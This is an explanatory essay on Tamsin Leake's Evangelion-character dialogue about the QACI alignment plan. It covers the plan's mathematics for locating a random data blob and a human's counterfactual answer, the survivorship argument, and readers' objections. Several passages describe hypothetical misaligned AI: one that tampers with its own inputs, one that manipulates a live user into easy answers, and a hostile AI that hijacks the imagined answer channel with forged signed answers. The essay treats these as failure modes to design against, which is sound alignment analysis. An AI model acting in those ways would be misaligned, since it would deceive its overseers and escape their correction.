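# Tamsin Leake's Evangelion dialogue on the QACI alignment plan

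## What is QACI, and why does the dialogue propose it?

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is a plan for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Under the plan, engineers would build a very capable AI whose goal is written entirely in mathematics. The mathematics would refer to the answer a particular human would have written to a question that nobody asked them. Tamsin Leake came up with the plan and keeps an index of the posts about it, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, which gives the pronunciation as "quashy".

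In spring 2023 Leake announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit that works on agent foundations, the part of alignment research that studies goal-directed agents in the abstract. QACI was its main project, and Leake expected significant progress within months to years. Leake posted the dialogue on the forum LessWrong that June, having written it with help from Julia Persson and a contributor who goes by mesaoptimizer. Its speakers are characters from the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, who discuss the plan in 17 numbered parts, and readers don't need to have seen the series. Ritsuko has the idea and explains it. Misato tests it and later derives much of the mathematics herself. Shinji asks beginner's questions, and Asuka, Kaji and Rei have small parts. Ritsuko practically speaks for Leake, including when she admits near the end that she never did mathematics seriously before QACI. Leake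 and Persson also wrote a companion post, the formal report, which defines the same mathematics from the bottom up.

Leake's earlier story about a user called Cindy is still the quickest introduction to the plan. Cindy knows how the scheme works. A program on her computer uses her webcam and perhaps other sources to generate a gigabyte of random data, which it shows her as the "question". Cindy writes an answer. A second program then launches an AI whose goal refers back to the interval that has just ended. The AI must maximise the utility function Cindy would have written if the gigabyte had instead contained the words "what should the utility function be?", padded with spaces. (A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is.) The AI cannot look the answer up, because the real Cindy only saw random data, so it has to work out what she would have written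 by learning about her and the world she lives in. A random gigabyte is very unlikely to occur anywhere else, so a mathematical definition that includes it can pick out this computer and this hour from all the possible worlds. Leake calls such a string a blob. The dialogue's version has the same basic structure, but the imagined answer scores the AI's actions instead of outcomes, and the human can pass the work on to further imagined sessions.

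### A goal that points to a person

Leake calls the general approach formal-goal alignment, where a formal goal is one made entirely of mathematics. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, which Leake posted in May 2023 under the username carado, divides the work into two parts. The first is to find a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and the second is to design an AI that takes in a formal goal and returns actions that pursue it. QACI is a candidate for the formal goal and does not describe how to build the AI.

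QACI defines the AI's goal mathematically because an AI that learns will revise its concepts, and a goal phrased in those concepts may come to mean something else. Leake added in a later comment that a loose definition also leaves a superintelligence free to choose "whichever values make its job easiest". But nobody can write human values down as a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the early writers on AI risk, emphasized this difficulty, and Shinji despairs over it at the end of part 1. One reader of Leake's May essay similarly objected that moral judgement rests on fuzzy pattern recognition, which does not compress into simple mathematics. A fair reply is that QACI's formula only has to specify where to find a person, who then supplies the values.

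Finding a person from inside a computer is awkward, though. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, as are its sensors and any successor it builds, whereas a textbook agent is separate from its problem, like a chess program from the board. Researchers call the resulting problems embedded agency. Misato runs into one of them in part 2, when she suggests asking the AI for the output that would make its predicted stream of inputs look like a nice world. She realises that an AI that succeeded at this would tamper with its inputs. Ritsuko's remedy is to give the AI a top-down description of a giant universe that contains it somewhere, and ask which of its actions there would give the universe the most expected utility.

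The top-down view comes from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification, and Assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. As Ritsuko describes it in part 6, the AI first locates itself among the possible worlds. It then looks for its precursor, a strongly goal-directed thing that had a large causal influence on it. This ought to be the human who launched the AI, and further criteria screen out false candidates. Finally, the AI extrapolates what the precursor wants and maximises that.

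Besides the top-down search, Leake took from PreDCA the idea of serving the user as they were at a fixed time before the launch. Misato sees the need for this in part 9. An AI that puts questions to a living user has every reason to manipulate the user, or the interface, into giving the answer that makes its job easiest. It has no such hold over an interval that closed before it started running. (It could still choose a manipulative imaginary question, as Misato also notices, so the humans fix the opening question in advance.)

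Leake changed the object of the search from a precursor to a string of bits. Detecting a precursor requires a mathematical definition of a goal-directed thing, and Ritsuko worries that an imperfect definition could return a nearby fly, or the process of evolution. A string of bits is a much simpler target. One can calculate how unlikely a long random string is to occur twice, and no comparable guarantee exists for agents. The choice also fits a difference in temperament. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes Kosoy's method as "desiderata-first", which means finding properties that would make an AI safe, then looking for algorithms that provably have them. Ritsuko says she doesn't want to build a whole theory of intelligence, only the minimum machine whose launch is a better bet than not launching it.

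Shinji objects to a target fixed in the past. People change, he says, so an AI should follow our values as they develop rather than freeze them at one afternoon in 2023. Misato answers that a reasonable person would want some things frozen, such as their standards for how they let themselves be persuaded, or their wish not to become someone who wants everyone to suffer. Ritsuko adds that a sensible user would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and settle their conflicts through philosophy, not one in which everyone watches that year's most popular television show.

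This brings the plan close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Ritsuko accepts the comparison and calls QACI an implementation of CEV. Elsewhere Leake has conceded that QACI does this only for one person or a small group, but argued that the limit is harmless if the chosen person wants everyone's values satisfied. On that view, a large part of alignment becomes finding somebody smart and reasonable whose good intentions will last. Leake grants that many people would fail at this, but says one suitable person or group is enough. Finding them may be easier than writing down human values, but the plan then depends heavily on a choice that mathematics can't help make.

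### The argument from survival

By 2023 most alignment researchers were working on large language models. In part 1, Shinji says intelligence turned out to take the form of language models that companies tune with human feedback, and he asks why anyone should still bother with agents that maximise a goal. Ritsuko replies with an argument from survivorship. She says that when somebody works out how to make an AI pursue a coherent goal and publishes it before alignment is solved, everyone dies shortly afterwards. In her account, language models are about as impressive as AI can get before that point. Anyone still alive will have seen only kinds of AI that don't kill them, so the harmlessness of language models is little evidence about powerful AI.

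Misato recognises this as anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists to do the reasoning, and would rather avoid it. Ritsuko argues that someone who survives twenty rounds of quantum Russian roulette and concludes that the gun is broken has also taken a position on anthropics. She thinks that conclusion is a mistake and that the gun can still kill them. The mistake is very natural, because if each round kills with even odds, the chance of surviving twenty is about one in a million. She says the only way to avoid anthropics is to set the evidence aside and ask from first principles whether technology tends towards agents. She thinks it does, for the reasons long given by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations.

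Suppose you give even odds to two hypotheses. In the first, lethal agents are easy to invent, and nine in ten timelines had ended by 2023. In the second, they are hard to invent, and no timeline had ended. Ordinary updating on the fact that you are alive lowers the first hypothesis from 50% to about 9%, while Ritsuko would leave it at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which is right. The self-indication assumption, a well-known rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist in your position, gives the 9%. Even if Ritsuko's rule is correct, it only stops survival from counting against her. It doesn't support the claim that agents are easy to build or that they kill everyone. She needs the MIRI arguments for that, which the dialogue mentions but doesn't set out.

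Commenters under the post raised several objections to the argument. Ritsuko had said that if every AI winter (a period when funding and interest dried up) was really a batch of timelines dying, we would not know. One commenter thought this was probably false, because humans may be unable to invent a catastrophic AI without some large minimum of computing power, experiment and researchers' time, which the world had not yet reached. If so, anyone who looks at how the best systems work and how people built them can infer that most timelines like ours are still going. The commenter still expected most of them to end badly, and allowed that the survivors' future history might contain many implausible coincidences, but thought the history so far could be explained without any.

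I don't see a good way around this objection for Ritsuko. The record of the timeline that continued is still visible, even though selection hides the timelines that ended.

We know that the computers of the 1980s were too slow for modern methods, whether or not other timelines died. Ritsuko also predicts that survivors will see "stranger and stranger" AI, but steady progress from more data and computing power does not look strange.

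Another commenter argued that capability, rather than pursuit of a coherent goal, is what makes an AI lethal. On this view, people can contain an AI that cannot reliably deceive them and cannot improve itself, whatever its goal. The example was ChaosGPT, an agent built with the explicit goal of destroying humanity, which got no further than writing about nuclear weapons. The commenter anticipated the objection that ChaosGPT did not pursue its goal coherently, and answered that it was too dumb to. Ritsuko's claim does seem to need a condition about capability, and that condition weakens the argument. If people can survive weak maximisers, they should get to see some before a lethal one arrives, unless the step from one to the other is very abrupt.

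One commenter objected to the reasoning in the roulette example. When evidence contradicts a model, the commenter wrote, you can update the model or dismiss the evidence as a run of outliers, and Ritsuko's kind of anthropics amounts to dismissing it. On this view, her rule would protect a bad model exactly where the stakes are highest. The objection is a little unfair, since a real selection effect is a legitimate reason to discount evidence. But anybody who predicts a catastrophe that has not happened can make the same argument, so it cannot make the prediction credible.

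In December 2026, AI agents are widely used and do a growing share of AI research. This is hard to reconcile with Ritsuko's claim, and harder still with her statement in part 3 that people can only see AI overtake them without recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), because they die soon after someone publishes it. Leake could answer that today's agents are not the coherent maximisers she meant. Whether AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting incoherently is still an open research question, which a January 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* examines. But Leake could give the same answer about any agent that people survive, and the claim would then rule out very little.

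Leake has said something close to it. In a comment from 2024 or earlier, Leake wrote that current AIs are "not representative of what dealing with powerful optimizers is like", and that the powerful ones will not wait to be studied. In another comment from the same period, Leake described a more practical route to the danger, in which even a controllable assistant can help somebody build an uncontrollable AI. More recently, Leake has recommended giving money to groups that try to slow AI down, and described the leading labs as fools who risk killing themselves along with everyone else. None of these statements revises the survivorship claim.

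The modest part of Ritsuko's conclusion does not depend on anthropic reasoning. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, says that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that alignment is still hard and unsolved. These views are consistent if future systems will differ from current ones in ways that matter.

### Goals that nobody can compute

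In part 2, Misato asks how an AI could follow a goal that mentions the entire universe when nobody can compute the universe. Ritsuko answers with a question about the people in the room. Among all worlds that start from some simple initial state and eventually lead to this room with the three of them in it, is Shinji more likely to be thinking about his dad or about the pope's uncle? Read literally, the question requires computing the whole history of the universe up to Shinji. Anyone can still make a sensible guess because they live in the world it describes and know something about it, and an AI smarter than people should guess at least as well.

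The reply addresses two separate difficulties. The history of a universe up to this afternoon may be a finite computation that is far too long to run. Kolmogorov simplicity, which QACI relies on throughout, gives more weight to objects with shorter descriptions, and no program can compute it exactly, even with unlimited time. In both cases, one can make good guesses about a quantity without calculating it. Leake's May essay similarly calls for a goal that a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would serve well, while the real AI only has to be good enough to act on it satisfactorily.

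The puzzle is an easy case, however, because it has two possible answers and one can ask Shinji afterwards. QACI needs an AI that picks the best of an enormous number of actions by their estimated scores, and the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose score was overestimated. Nobody can check the AI's guess against what the human would have written, since the human never saw the question. So the puzzle shows that an uncomputable goal can have content for an AI that cannot compute it, but Ritsuko does not estimate how accurate the guesses would have to be for the plan to be safe.

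Misato also doubts that an AI, being alien, could guess about Shinji the way other humans can. Ritsuko replies that the AI could always ask some humans, which proves that it can make reasonable guesses. This fits poorly with part 4, where she wants the AI in a strong box, with a single action as its only meaningful output. Such an AI couldn't ask anyone before acting. At best it could launch a successor that does, but it would already have had to guess well enough to build the right successor. One commenter concluded from the constraints on the boxed AI that it would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all. Another asked whether the top-down view assumes unlimited computing power, and was not persuaded by a reply suggesting that the rest of the post deals with this.

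Shinji then asks what happens if the mathematics describes strange alien worlds instead of this one. Ritsuko tells him to stop moving the goalposts. She says there are two problems, making the mathematics point to the right thing and building an AI that is good at solving it. She argues that you can solve each problem by assuming the other is solved, which gives you two solutions that work together.

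This would be circular as pure logic, since two promises that depend on each other can both fail, but it is ordinary practice in engineering. Two crews can build a bridge from opposite banks if they agree beforehand where the halves will meet. QACI's halves meet at an AI that does its best to solve whatever mathematical problem it receives and does nothing else. But the halves are less independent than Ritsuko makes them sound. A weak solver might never find a small flaw in the goal, while a strong one would search thoroughly, so assuming a very capable AI makes the pointing problem harder.

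The dialogue explains only one of the two halves, the pointing problem, which the characters work through on the whiteboard. When Shinji asks how anyone would build the solver, Misato looks into the next room, where Kaji is leaning on a wall and pretending not to listen, and they drop the subject. Ritsuko says that the lack of a published method is little evidence that the method is difficult, since people would not survive long after its publication. The survivorship argument thus also explains why the dialogue has no design for the AI, and the reader has to take that half on trust.

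## How does the plan find a piece of data in the world and replace it?

Ritsuko hasn't put any of her idea into mathematics when the conversation starts. In part 5 of *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, she wheels in a whiteboard and works from the top down. Her first line is only a sketch. To score an action, go through every hypothesis h about the world and add up

Prior(h) × LooksLikeThisWorld(h) × HowGood(action, h)

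The first factor is a hypothesis's weight before any evidence, the second is how well it matches our world, and the third is how good the action would be under that hypothesis. The third will come from a human's answer, but the AI's goal can't point to a human until the first two are defined.

The weights come from distributions. A distribution over a set gives each element a number between 0 and 1, which Leake calls its mass. The masses add up to at most 1, rather than exactly 1 as in ordinary probability, so a distribution may give one option 0.3, another 0.2, and leave the remaining 0.5 unassigned. The plan later uses the total mass to measure how easily a search found its target.

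### Realityfluid

For the prior, Ritsuko imagines a single program that runs every possible computation, a little of each at a time. Our universe is somewhere in that run, along with every other universe a computer could simulate, so a hypothesis only has to specify where in the run we are. Realityfluid is the weight each step of the run receives. Misato says it works much like probability, except that it measures how real things are instead of what we believe. Shinji asks why the total should be finite if there might be an infinite amount of stuff. She answers that an infinite total breaks everything. It would certainly break the scoring, since a weighted average requires weights with a finite sum.

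So later steps have to get less. Misato suggests giving step n a weight of 1/2ⁿ, which adds up to exactly 1. Ritsuko thinks this shrinks too fast and prefers 1/n². At step 1,000 her rule gives one in a million, while Misato's gives about 10⁻³⁰¹. Under Misato's rule, an event that happens ten steps later counts about a thousand times less. Under Ritsuko's, an event has to happen twice as late to count four times less. (The weights 1/n² add up to about 1.64, so one has to scale them down a little.)

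Ritsuko's reason comes from *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which she hands to Shinji. Computer scientists usually treat a task as feasible if the number of steps grows like a power of its size, and as infeasible if it grows exponentially. Ritsuko applies this distinction to existence, arguing that a world that appears after a great deal of computation should still count as real, and that only worlds with exponentially small weights should count as not existing.

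Shinji asks why the exponent is 2 and not 1.01 or 37. Ritsuko admits that those would work too, but says that at some point you have to pick something, and 2 is a natural, simple number. A commenter under the dialogue made the same complaint and didn't think an appeal to Occam's razor was very mathematical. The complaint is fair, because the argument from complexity rules out 1/2ⁿ but doesn't determine which power to use. If one world appears in half as many steps as another, it gets four times the weight with an exponent of 2, and over a hundred billion times with an exponent of 37. Ritsuko doesn't check whether the AI would choose the same action under both. When Misato asks whether the mathematics could be fixed if this whole view turned out to be wrong, Ritsuko says it depends on how it is wrong.

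Another commenter rejected realityfluid. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch, and physicists weight the branches by Born measure. The commenter said all branches could be equally real, and that expecting outcomes in proportion to Born measure is only rational for someone who already cares about it. Leake asked how we could ever determine how real something is, if not by how much we expect to observe it. QACI can survive this objection, since its formula needs some weighting, whatever we call it. But if the weighting is a matter of preference, then Leake has put a value judgement into the goal before the human has answered anything.

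Leake defended the inverse-square rule again in a later post, *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, where a commenter proposed a more principled alternative. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal for prediction, gives more weight to shorter programs, and its weights add up to no more than 1. Leake pointed out that a program that runs a whole world may contain infinitely many copies of you, which still need to be weighted. The commenter suggested applying the same preference for short descriptions to the copies' positions. Leake found "one over their square" more natural and a lot simpler.

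The commenter had the better technical argument. Weighting steps by how briefly they can be described gives every step at least a fixed fraction of the weight that 1/n² gives it, and gives certain steps far more. Step 10¹⁰⁰, for example, comes extremely late but can be described in a few symbols. This extra weight is also the drawback, since it seems odd that a world should be more real because it appears at a round number.

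Ritsuko also wants the universal program to run on a quantum computer. An ordinary computer may need exponentially many steps to simulate a universe like ours, and her rule would then make us almost unreal. Leake and Persson therefore build the formal report's sketch of physics on a quantum Turing machine. In the later post, however, Leake favours ordinary computation with inverse-square weights, and treats our existence as evidence against many worlds. If Leake is right, the formal report's physics needs replacing. Another commenter on that post suspected that any weighting by speed leads to trouble, since it favours worlds that compute your brain accurately and approximate everything else.

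Shinji also worries that the universe seems to be made of real numbers instead of discrete steps. Ritsuko says the universal program can approximate such a universe with one binary digit of precision, then start again with two, and so on. Eventually, any place a finite distance from the beginning will be computed so precisely that its inhabitants won't notice the approximation. When Shinji protests that those people are only approximations of us, she says he could be one of them and couldn't tell.

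### Splitting a world into a blob and everything else

The second factor in Ritsuko's sketch has to pick out our world, and she wants to do this by finding a blob of data in it. Her example in part 7 is a universe made of Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. A world-state is the set of live cells at one moment. Where a file is in the grid depends on how the computer that stores it is built, and nobody wants to write those details into the goal.

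The formula considers every program f that takes in a whole world-state ω and returns a string of bits. Misato first tries collecting all the programs that return the blob b when given ω. Ritsuko says a bare set isn't useful. For any world and any blob, some program ignores the world and prints the blob, so the programs need weights.

For these she uses Kolmogorov simplicity, written K⁻. In the standard version, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions in passing, the weight is two to the minus the length of the shortest encoding. Something that takes six bits to describe gets 1/64, and each further bit halves it. A program that finds a complicated blob in the world can be short, whereas a program that prints the blob has to contain it. The total simplicity of all the programs that return b then measures how much of b there is in ω. (Ritsuko describes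 this total as how hard the blob is to find, but a larger total means that it's easier.)

The plan depends on what a person would have written if the blob had been different, so it has to replace the blob as well as find it. Ritsuko therefore has f return both the blob b and a second string, τ (tau), which holds everything else in the world-state. A second program, g, reconstructs a world from a blob and τ. Given a counterfactual blob b′ and the same τ, g returns a world in which b′ replaces b.

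Misato writes down the obvious condition, that g should return the original world when it gets the original blob. Shinji notices that this isn't enough, because g has to work on every other blob of the same length as well. But what should the result be? Nobody knows what the altered world looks like in detail. Ritsuko's solution is to require that f can find the new blob again:

f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′

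Shinji asks whether this is circular. She says yes and no, and admits that it leaves f and g a lot of freedom, perhaps too much.

The generalised condition allows more freedom than the characters notice, because it drops Misato's original requirement without replacing it. A program f could discard everything except the blob and return an empty τ, and g could then put each b′ into a blank world. This pair would pass the test, although g never returns the original world. This matters in part 16, where Ritsuko recovers a world-state by putting its own blob back in, which only works if g returns the original. Adding the condition g(b, τ) = ω would fix the problem.

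The characters add two factors that give bad pairs less weight. Ritsuko adds SimilarPasts, a number between 0 and 1 measuring how much history the original and altered worlds share. Leake and Persson calculate it by taking each possible earlier world-state and multiplying how strongly it leads to the original world by how strongly it leads to the altered one. A blank world with a blob in it should score low. Misato adds a running-time factor, R, which penalizes programs that take many steps.

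Ritsuko then decides to measure the simplicity of f and g together, because taking a world apart and putting it back together require much of the same knowledge. A joint description only has to contain that knowledge once.

The result is the procedure Leake calls Loc. It gives a mass to each way of replacing the blob, written γ, which is a function that takes b′ and returns the altered world g(b′, τ). For a blob of n bits in the universe that starts from an initial state α,

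Loc(α, ω, b)(γ) = the sum of K⁻(f, g) × 1/2ⁿ × SimilarPasts(ω, γ(b′)) / (R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, γ(b′)))

The sum covers every b′ and every pair of programs that produces γ, splits ω into b and τ, and passes the test. There are 2ⁿ counterfactual blobs, so the factor 1/2ⁿ turns the sum over them into an average. A way of replacing the blob gets more mass if simple, fast programs can do it and the resulting worlds share most of their past with ours. The size of τ, which has to hold the rest of the universe, doesn't count against a pair. Later parts add a rule about which moment in time to search but keep the core the same.

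Nobody has to write f or g. The formula refers to all possible programs, and the AI has to guess which of them carry most of the mass.

### Multiplying confidence

By part 8 the sums have become hard to read. Shinji asks why so many unrelated quantities are being multiplied, and Ritsuko says each one is a degree of confidence that this term captures what they want, so multiplication works like the word "and". She then invents a notation called constrained mass, written M[V], with a list beneath it of variables, the distributions they come from, and then conditions. M[V] is calculated by taking every combination of values that meets the conditions, multiplying V by the masses of those values, and adding up the results.

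Leake and Persson give an example simple enough to work out by hand. They let x be 1, 2 or 3, with masses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They choose either the minimum or the maximum function, with mass ½ each, apply it to x and 2, and keep only odd x. For x = 1, the results are 1 and 2, which contribute 0.05 and 0.1. For x = 3, they are 2 and 3, which contribute 0.3 and 0.45. These contributions add up to a constrained mass of 0.9.

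An ordinary conditional average would divide this by 0.4, the mass of the odd values, and get 2.25. Constrained mass omits that division, so a world where the blob is hard to find has less influence on the final score, without the need for a separate rule.

Shinji is sceptical of home-made probability notation but agrees that it's easier to read.

### A world of four bits

A toy example, invented for this report, shows how the parts of Loc fit together. Suppose the whole world is the string 1011 and the blob is 10. Let f cut the string in half, so that b = 10 and τ = 11, and let g join the halves again. If b′ = 01, then g returns 0111. Applying f to 0111 gives back 01 and 11, as the test requires. The other three possible blobs also pass.

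Say that f and g together have a simplicity of 1/64. The shared-past value is 1 when b′ is the original blob, because the world is then unchanged, and suppose it is 0.5 for each of the other three. The average is 0.625. If the two programs always take 8 steps in total, this pair contributes

1/64 × 0.625 / 8 ≈ 0.0012

The world 0011 doesn't begin with 10, but an f that flips the first bit before reporting the first half can still "find" the blob there (in programmers' terms, it XORs the first two bits with 10). It returns b = 10 and τ = 11. If g flips the first bit back when it rebuilds the world, then given b′ = 01 it returns 1111, and f correctly reads 01 from that. The pair passes the test for every b′ and would even satisfy Misato's original condition.

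The only thing wrong with this pair is that its programs contain the blob itself, the string 10. That makes their description two bits longer, and the standard weighting divides their weight by four as a result. This is a small penalty, but a random gigabyte would add 8 billion bits, and the weight would be multiplied by a number with more than two billion zeros after the decimal point.

This is why the blob has to be both huge and random. A gigabyte of zeros would be no use, because a very short program can print it. An honest pair also needs some length to specify how computer memory works in our physics and which computer to read, but this should be tiny compared with the blob. About 600 bits can pick out any point in the observable universe, down to the smallest length physicists consider meaningful. Nobody knows how long a program must be to read a memory chip from a description of its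 particles, but it would be surprising if it came anywhere near a gigabyte.

The size of the blob doesn't protect against real copies of it elsewhere in the world, because an f that actually locates data in the world can find those copies just as well.

### Shared directions

The plan has to find a second blob, which holds the human's answer. In part 14, Ritsuko worries that Loc might find the question and the answer in unrelated ways, such as reading the question from a laptop's memory and the answer from some strange encoding of the weather. She introduces a location prior, written ξ (xi), a string of bits that every search can use and that the formula penalizes only once. It might describe how to read the memory of a computer on Earth. Each search then only has to specify the computer, the part of its memory and the time.

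Suppose the general method takes 1,000 bits to describe and each address takes another 100. Two searches that share the method take 1,200 bits in total, while two searches with different methods of the same length take 2,200. The pair that shares a method therefore gets 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much mass. Misato notices that once the prior is fixed, the masses no longer sum to 1, because only pairs that contain that prior are left. Ritsuko rescales them so that they do.

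In part 16 Shinji says there ought to be better ways to select hypotheses that look like our world. An AI agent normally gets a stream of observations, but the one-shot AI acts only once, so the engineers have to give it everything in advance. Ritsuko suggests a large "observation" blob, μ₁, such as a dump of Wikipedia or a working language model. The formula first searches some universe for a moment that contains μ₁, then searches that moment's future for the question blob, so a universe without our Wikipedia, for example, gets almost no mass.

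She then adds a second observation, μ₂, with mostly the same content plus newer material. The engineers would make it after the question blob but before they launch the AI, so that the question lies between the two observations. To enforce this order, the formula requires μ₂'s world-state to be more in the future of the question's world-state than the reverse. Ritsuko calls this a bit hacky.

Shinji asks whether they could just connect the AI to the internet. Ritsuko likes a version of this in which the observation is a fixed table of web pages and the computer fetches each page only when the AI looks it up. The AI would never see a page change, so it could treat the internet as one enormous mathematical object. Misato thinks the security problems probably rule this out, and Ritsuko agrees.

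Ritsuko immediately rejects his other suggestion, which is to let the location prior draw on the observations, even though Wikipedia contains a lot of information about computers and where they are. If the prior already contained μ₁ and μ₂, a program could return them as constants without examining the world. This is the cheat from the four-bit world, except that the program no longer has to store the blob itself. Every universe, even an empty one, would then appear to contain our Wikipedia, so the AI could no longer learn anything from the observations about which world it is in.

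## What is the human asked, and what does the AI output?

After Loc finds the question blob, the formula can replace it with a message. In part 9 of Leake's dialogue, Ritsuko explains the real-world procedure that makes this useful. A user generates the random blob on a computer and reads it straight away. If it looks random, which it always will in reality, the user does nothing. If it looks like a message, the user treats it as a question and stores an answer in a second blob. The real user never answers anything, but the procedure makes it fairly predictable what they would have done if a question had appeared.

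The formula replaces the original blob with a fixed request, such as "please return a good scoring function over actions", padded with zeros to the same length. Ritsuko gives the imagined user about a week to reply. The swap has to happen before the user reads the random data, or the request will get no answer. Loc selects the earliest moment at which a given search finds the blob, which should fall just before anyone reads it.

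The week comes before the AI's launch so that the AI cannot influence the person. In part 9, Ritsuko plans to enforce this by locating another blob that identifies the AI and requiring that blob to come causally after the answer. The finished formula puts the second observation blob after the question but does not require the answer to come before an AI.

Humans write the first question in advance, and imagined users write all the later ones. The AI doesn't write any of them, because it could choose a question that manipulates the imagined user.

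### Recognising the answer

The first version of the QACI formula goes through every possible string and measures how easily Loc can find it in the futures of the altered world. Misato notices that this favours whatever is easiest to find, whether or not anybody wrote it as an answer. Ritsuko's solution is to have the user attach a signature to the answer. The signature is a long cryptographic hash, a string calculated from the answer and some information closely tied to our world. If either changes, the hash changes completely. The formula then searches only for strings with a valid signature.

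The signing lets the formula recognise an imagined answer, though one reader of Leake and Persson's formal report couldn't see any purpose for it. In Leake's earlier post *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the AI receives a real answer along with the real question, so the formula can look for an imagined answer in the same place as the real one. The dialogue has no real answer, so it needs another way to recognise an imagined one.

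Leake and Persson make the signature 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, which would leave about 730 megabytes of a one-gigabyte blob for the answer. They also calculate the signature from the imagined question, so that a reply to one question can't pass as a reply to another.

But anyone who knows the question and the answer can recalculate a signature, which isn't true of a random blob. One of Loc's search programs could therefore calculate the signature for a short answer that nobody wrote, and "find" it almost anywhere. The hash is supposed to be slow to compute, and Loc gives less mass to slow programs, but Leake and Persson would eventually like a definition that checks whether a search program is computing the hash. In part 17, Ritsuko suggests requiring the search programs to be agents that are trying to locate the blob in the intended way. This would bring back the problem of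 defining an agent, which Leake switched to bitstrings to avoid.

Misato also worries that a hostile AI launched after the imagined week could fill everything within its reach with signed answers that suit its own goals. Ritsuko changes Loc so that each search counts only the closest moment at which it succeeds. She hopes most of the mass will then go to answers from shortly after the question, when the human is the one writing them.

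The rule does less than she suggests, because it only compares moments that contain the same answer. It stops a hostile AI from gaining mass by keeping one answer in place for a million years. But if the AI's answer differs from the human's, both stay in the distribution, and the AI's only disadvantage is that later moments get less weight. Under the formal report's inverse-square rule, an answer that appears after a year gets about 2,700 times less weight than one that appears after a week. Under the standard version of Kolmogorov simplicity, the AI could make up for this by planting its answer somewhere that takes 12 fewer bits to describe.

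### Notes to the next copy

The formula evaluates the answer as mathematics. In Leake and Persson's simple example, a formula that requires a whole number evaluates "1+2" to 3 and "hello" to nothing. QACI returns a distribution over answers instead of only the most likely one, so the formula can skip any that don't evaluate to a scoring function.

Because a week is not long to work out how a superintelligence should act, Ritsuko first suggests feeding each answer back to the user as a new question until an answer begins with a phrase like "okay, i'm done for sure". In part 11 she finds a more flexible method, letting the answer itself contain another call to QACI. The first imagined user might spend the week making notes and then return an expression that means "whatever I would answer if the question were these notes". A second copy of the user then starts the same week with no memory of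 the first copy's work, reads the notes and improves them. The copies can repeat this for as long as they like.

The notes can also include the results of calculations that no computer could finish. For example, a user can ask whether some program ever halts and have the next copy read the answer. Ritsuko calls this a mathematical oracle. The oracle exists only in the definition, so the real AI has to predict what a person would write after reading a result that the AI may not have.

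Each copy also needs to know how to call the next one. Shinji suggests that the user could return the whole formula, but Ritsuko says errors might build up if every call had to search for the question again. If each search had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 500 in a row were all right would be less than 1%. She has the formula pass the original question's location to the user's mathematics, which can reuse it. This removes only some of the risk, since every call still has to search for its own answer.

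A commenter on the narrative explanation called the plan a minor variation on HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The commenter thought it led to largely similar problems. Leake said in later comments that nobody fixes the length or shape of the process in advance, because each user decides whether to call one copy, several, or some entirely different procedure. Leake also likes that the setup involves no AI and could have been explained before the industrial revolution, as a way of sending messages to yourself at a fixed point in the past. These design differences don't remove the problems of relying on a very long chain of people.

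One problem is accidents. The same commenter imagined Cindy getting hit by a truck millions of steps in, or dropping a coffee cup on the keyboard and typing rubbish that the AI mistakes for mathematics. In reply, Leake suggested asking 1,000 Cindys slightly different versions of each question and combining their answers, ignoring any that are missing or garbled. Ritsuko gives much the same answer in the dialogue, saying that users can build enormous graphs of calls in which later copies check earlier ones. If an accident ruined one week in 10,000, a single chain of a million weeks would run into about 100 accidents, but 1,000 independent copies would almost never all fail at once. Leake acknowledged that the first call has no such backup.

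Redundancy helps much less against mistakes that the copies share. A persuasive bad idea in the notes could convince all 1,000 Cindys, since they are the same person. Leake's only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. Another commenter doubted that Cindy would ever solve alignment when she loses her memory every time and can keep only a gigabyte of notes. Someone replied that a gigabyte is about a billion letters, but conceded that a lot depends on whether a human-level intelligence can solve alignment at all. The first commenter had suggested using the whole alignment community for six months instead of one person for a few hours. This would bring more knowledge and disagreement into each step, but the longer interval would also leave more time for something to go wrong.

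In the worst failure, someone in the imagined world launches a hostile AI before the user has answered. The AI could work out that it is in a hypothetical world, take over the answer channel and write a scoring function for the real AI. Leake first hoped that this wouldn't happen during the interval, then wondered whether the graph of Cindys would help, but thought it probably wouldn't because the hostile AI could hack them too. Ritsuko lists this problem last among the open problems in part 17, and Misato admits that she hadn't thought of it.

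It is hard to say how likely this is. If each replayed week had an independent one-in-a-million chance of someone launching such an AI, there would be a 63% chance of it happening at least once in a million calls. The risks are not independent, since every call replays the same week with a different message on one computer. If nobody is close to launching such an AI that week, the danger might be very small in every replay. The engineers would have to choose the week well and be confident about what other people were building in secret.

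### Learning that you are imaginary

The real blob is random, so a user who sees a readable message can infer that they are inside a hypothetical. In part 12, Shinji asks whether realizing this could drive the user crazy, especially if they also have a mathematical oracle. Ritsuko tells him not to panic, but says that the three of them are fictional too. Her evidence is that they are discussing AI alignment in a high-tech compound for giant robots that fight aliens.

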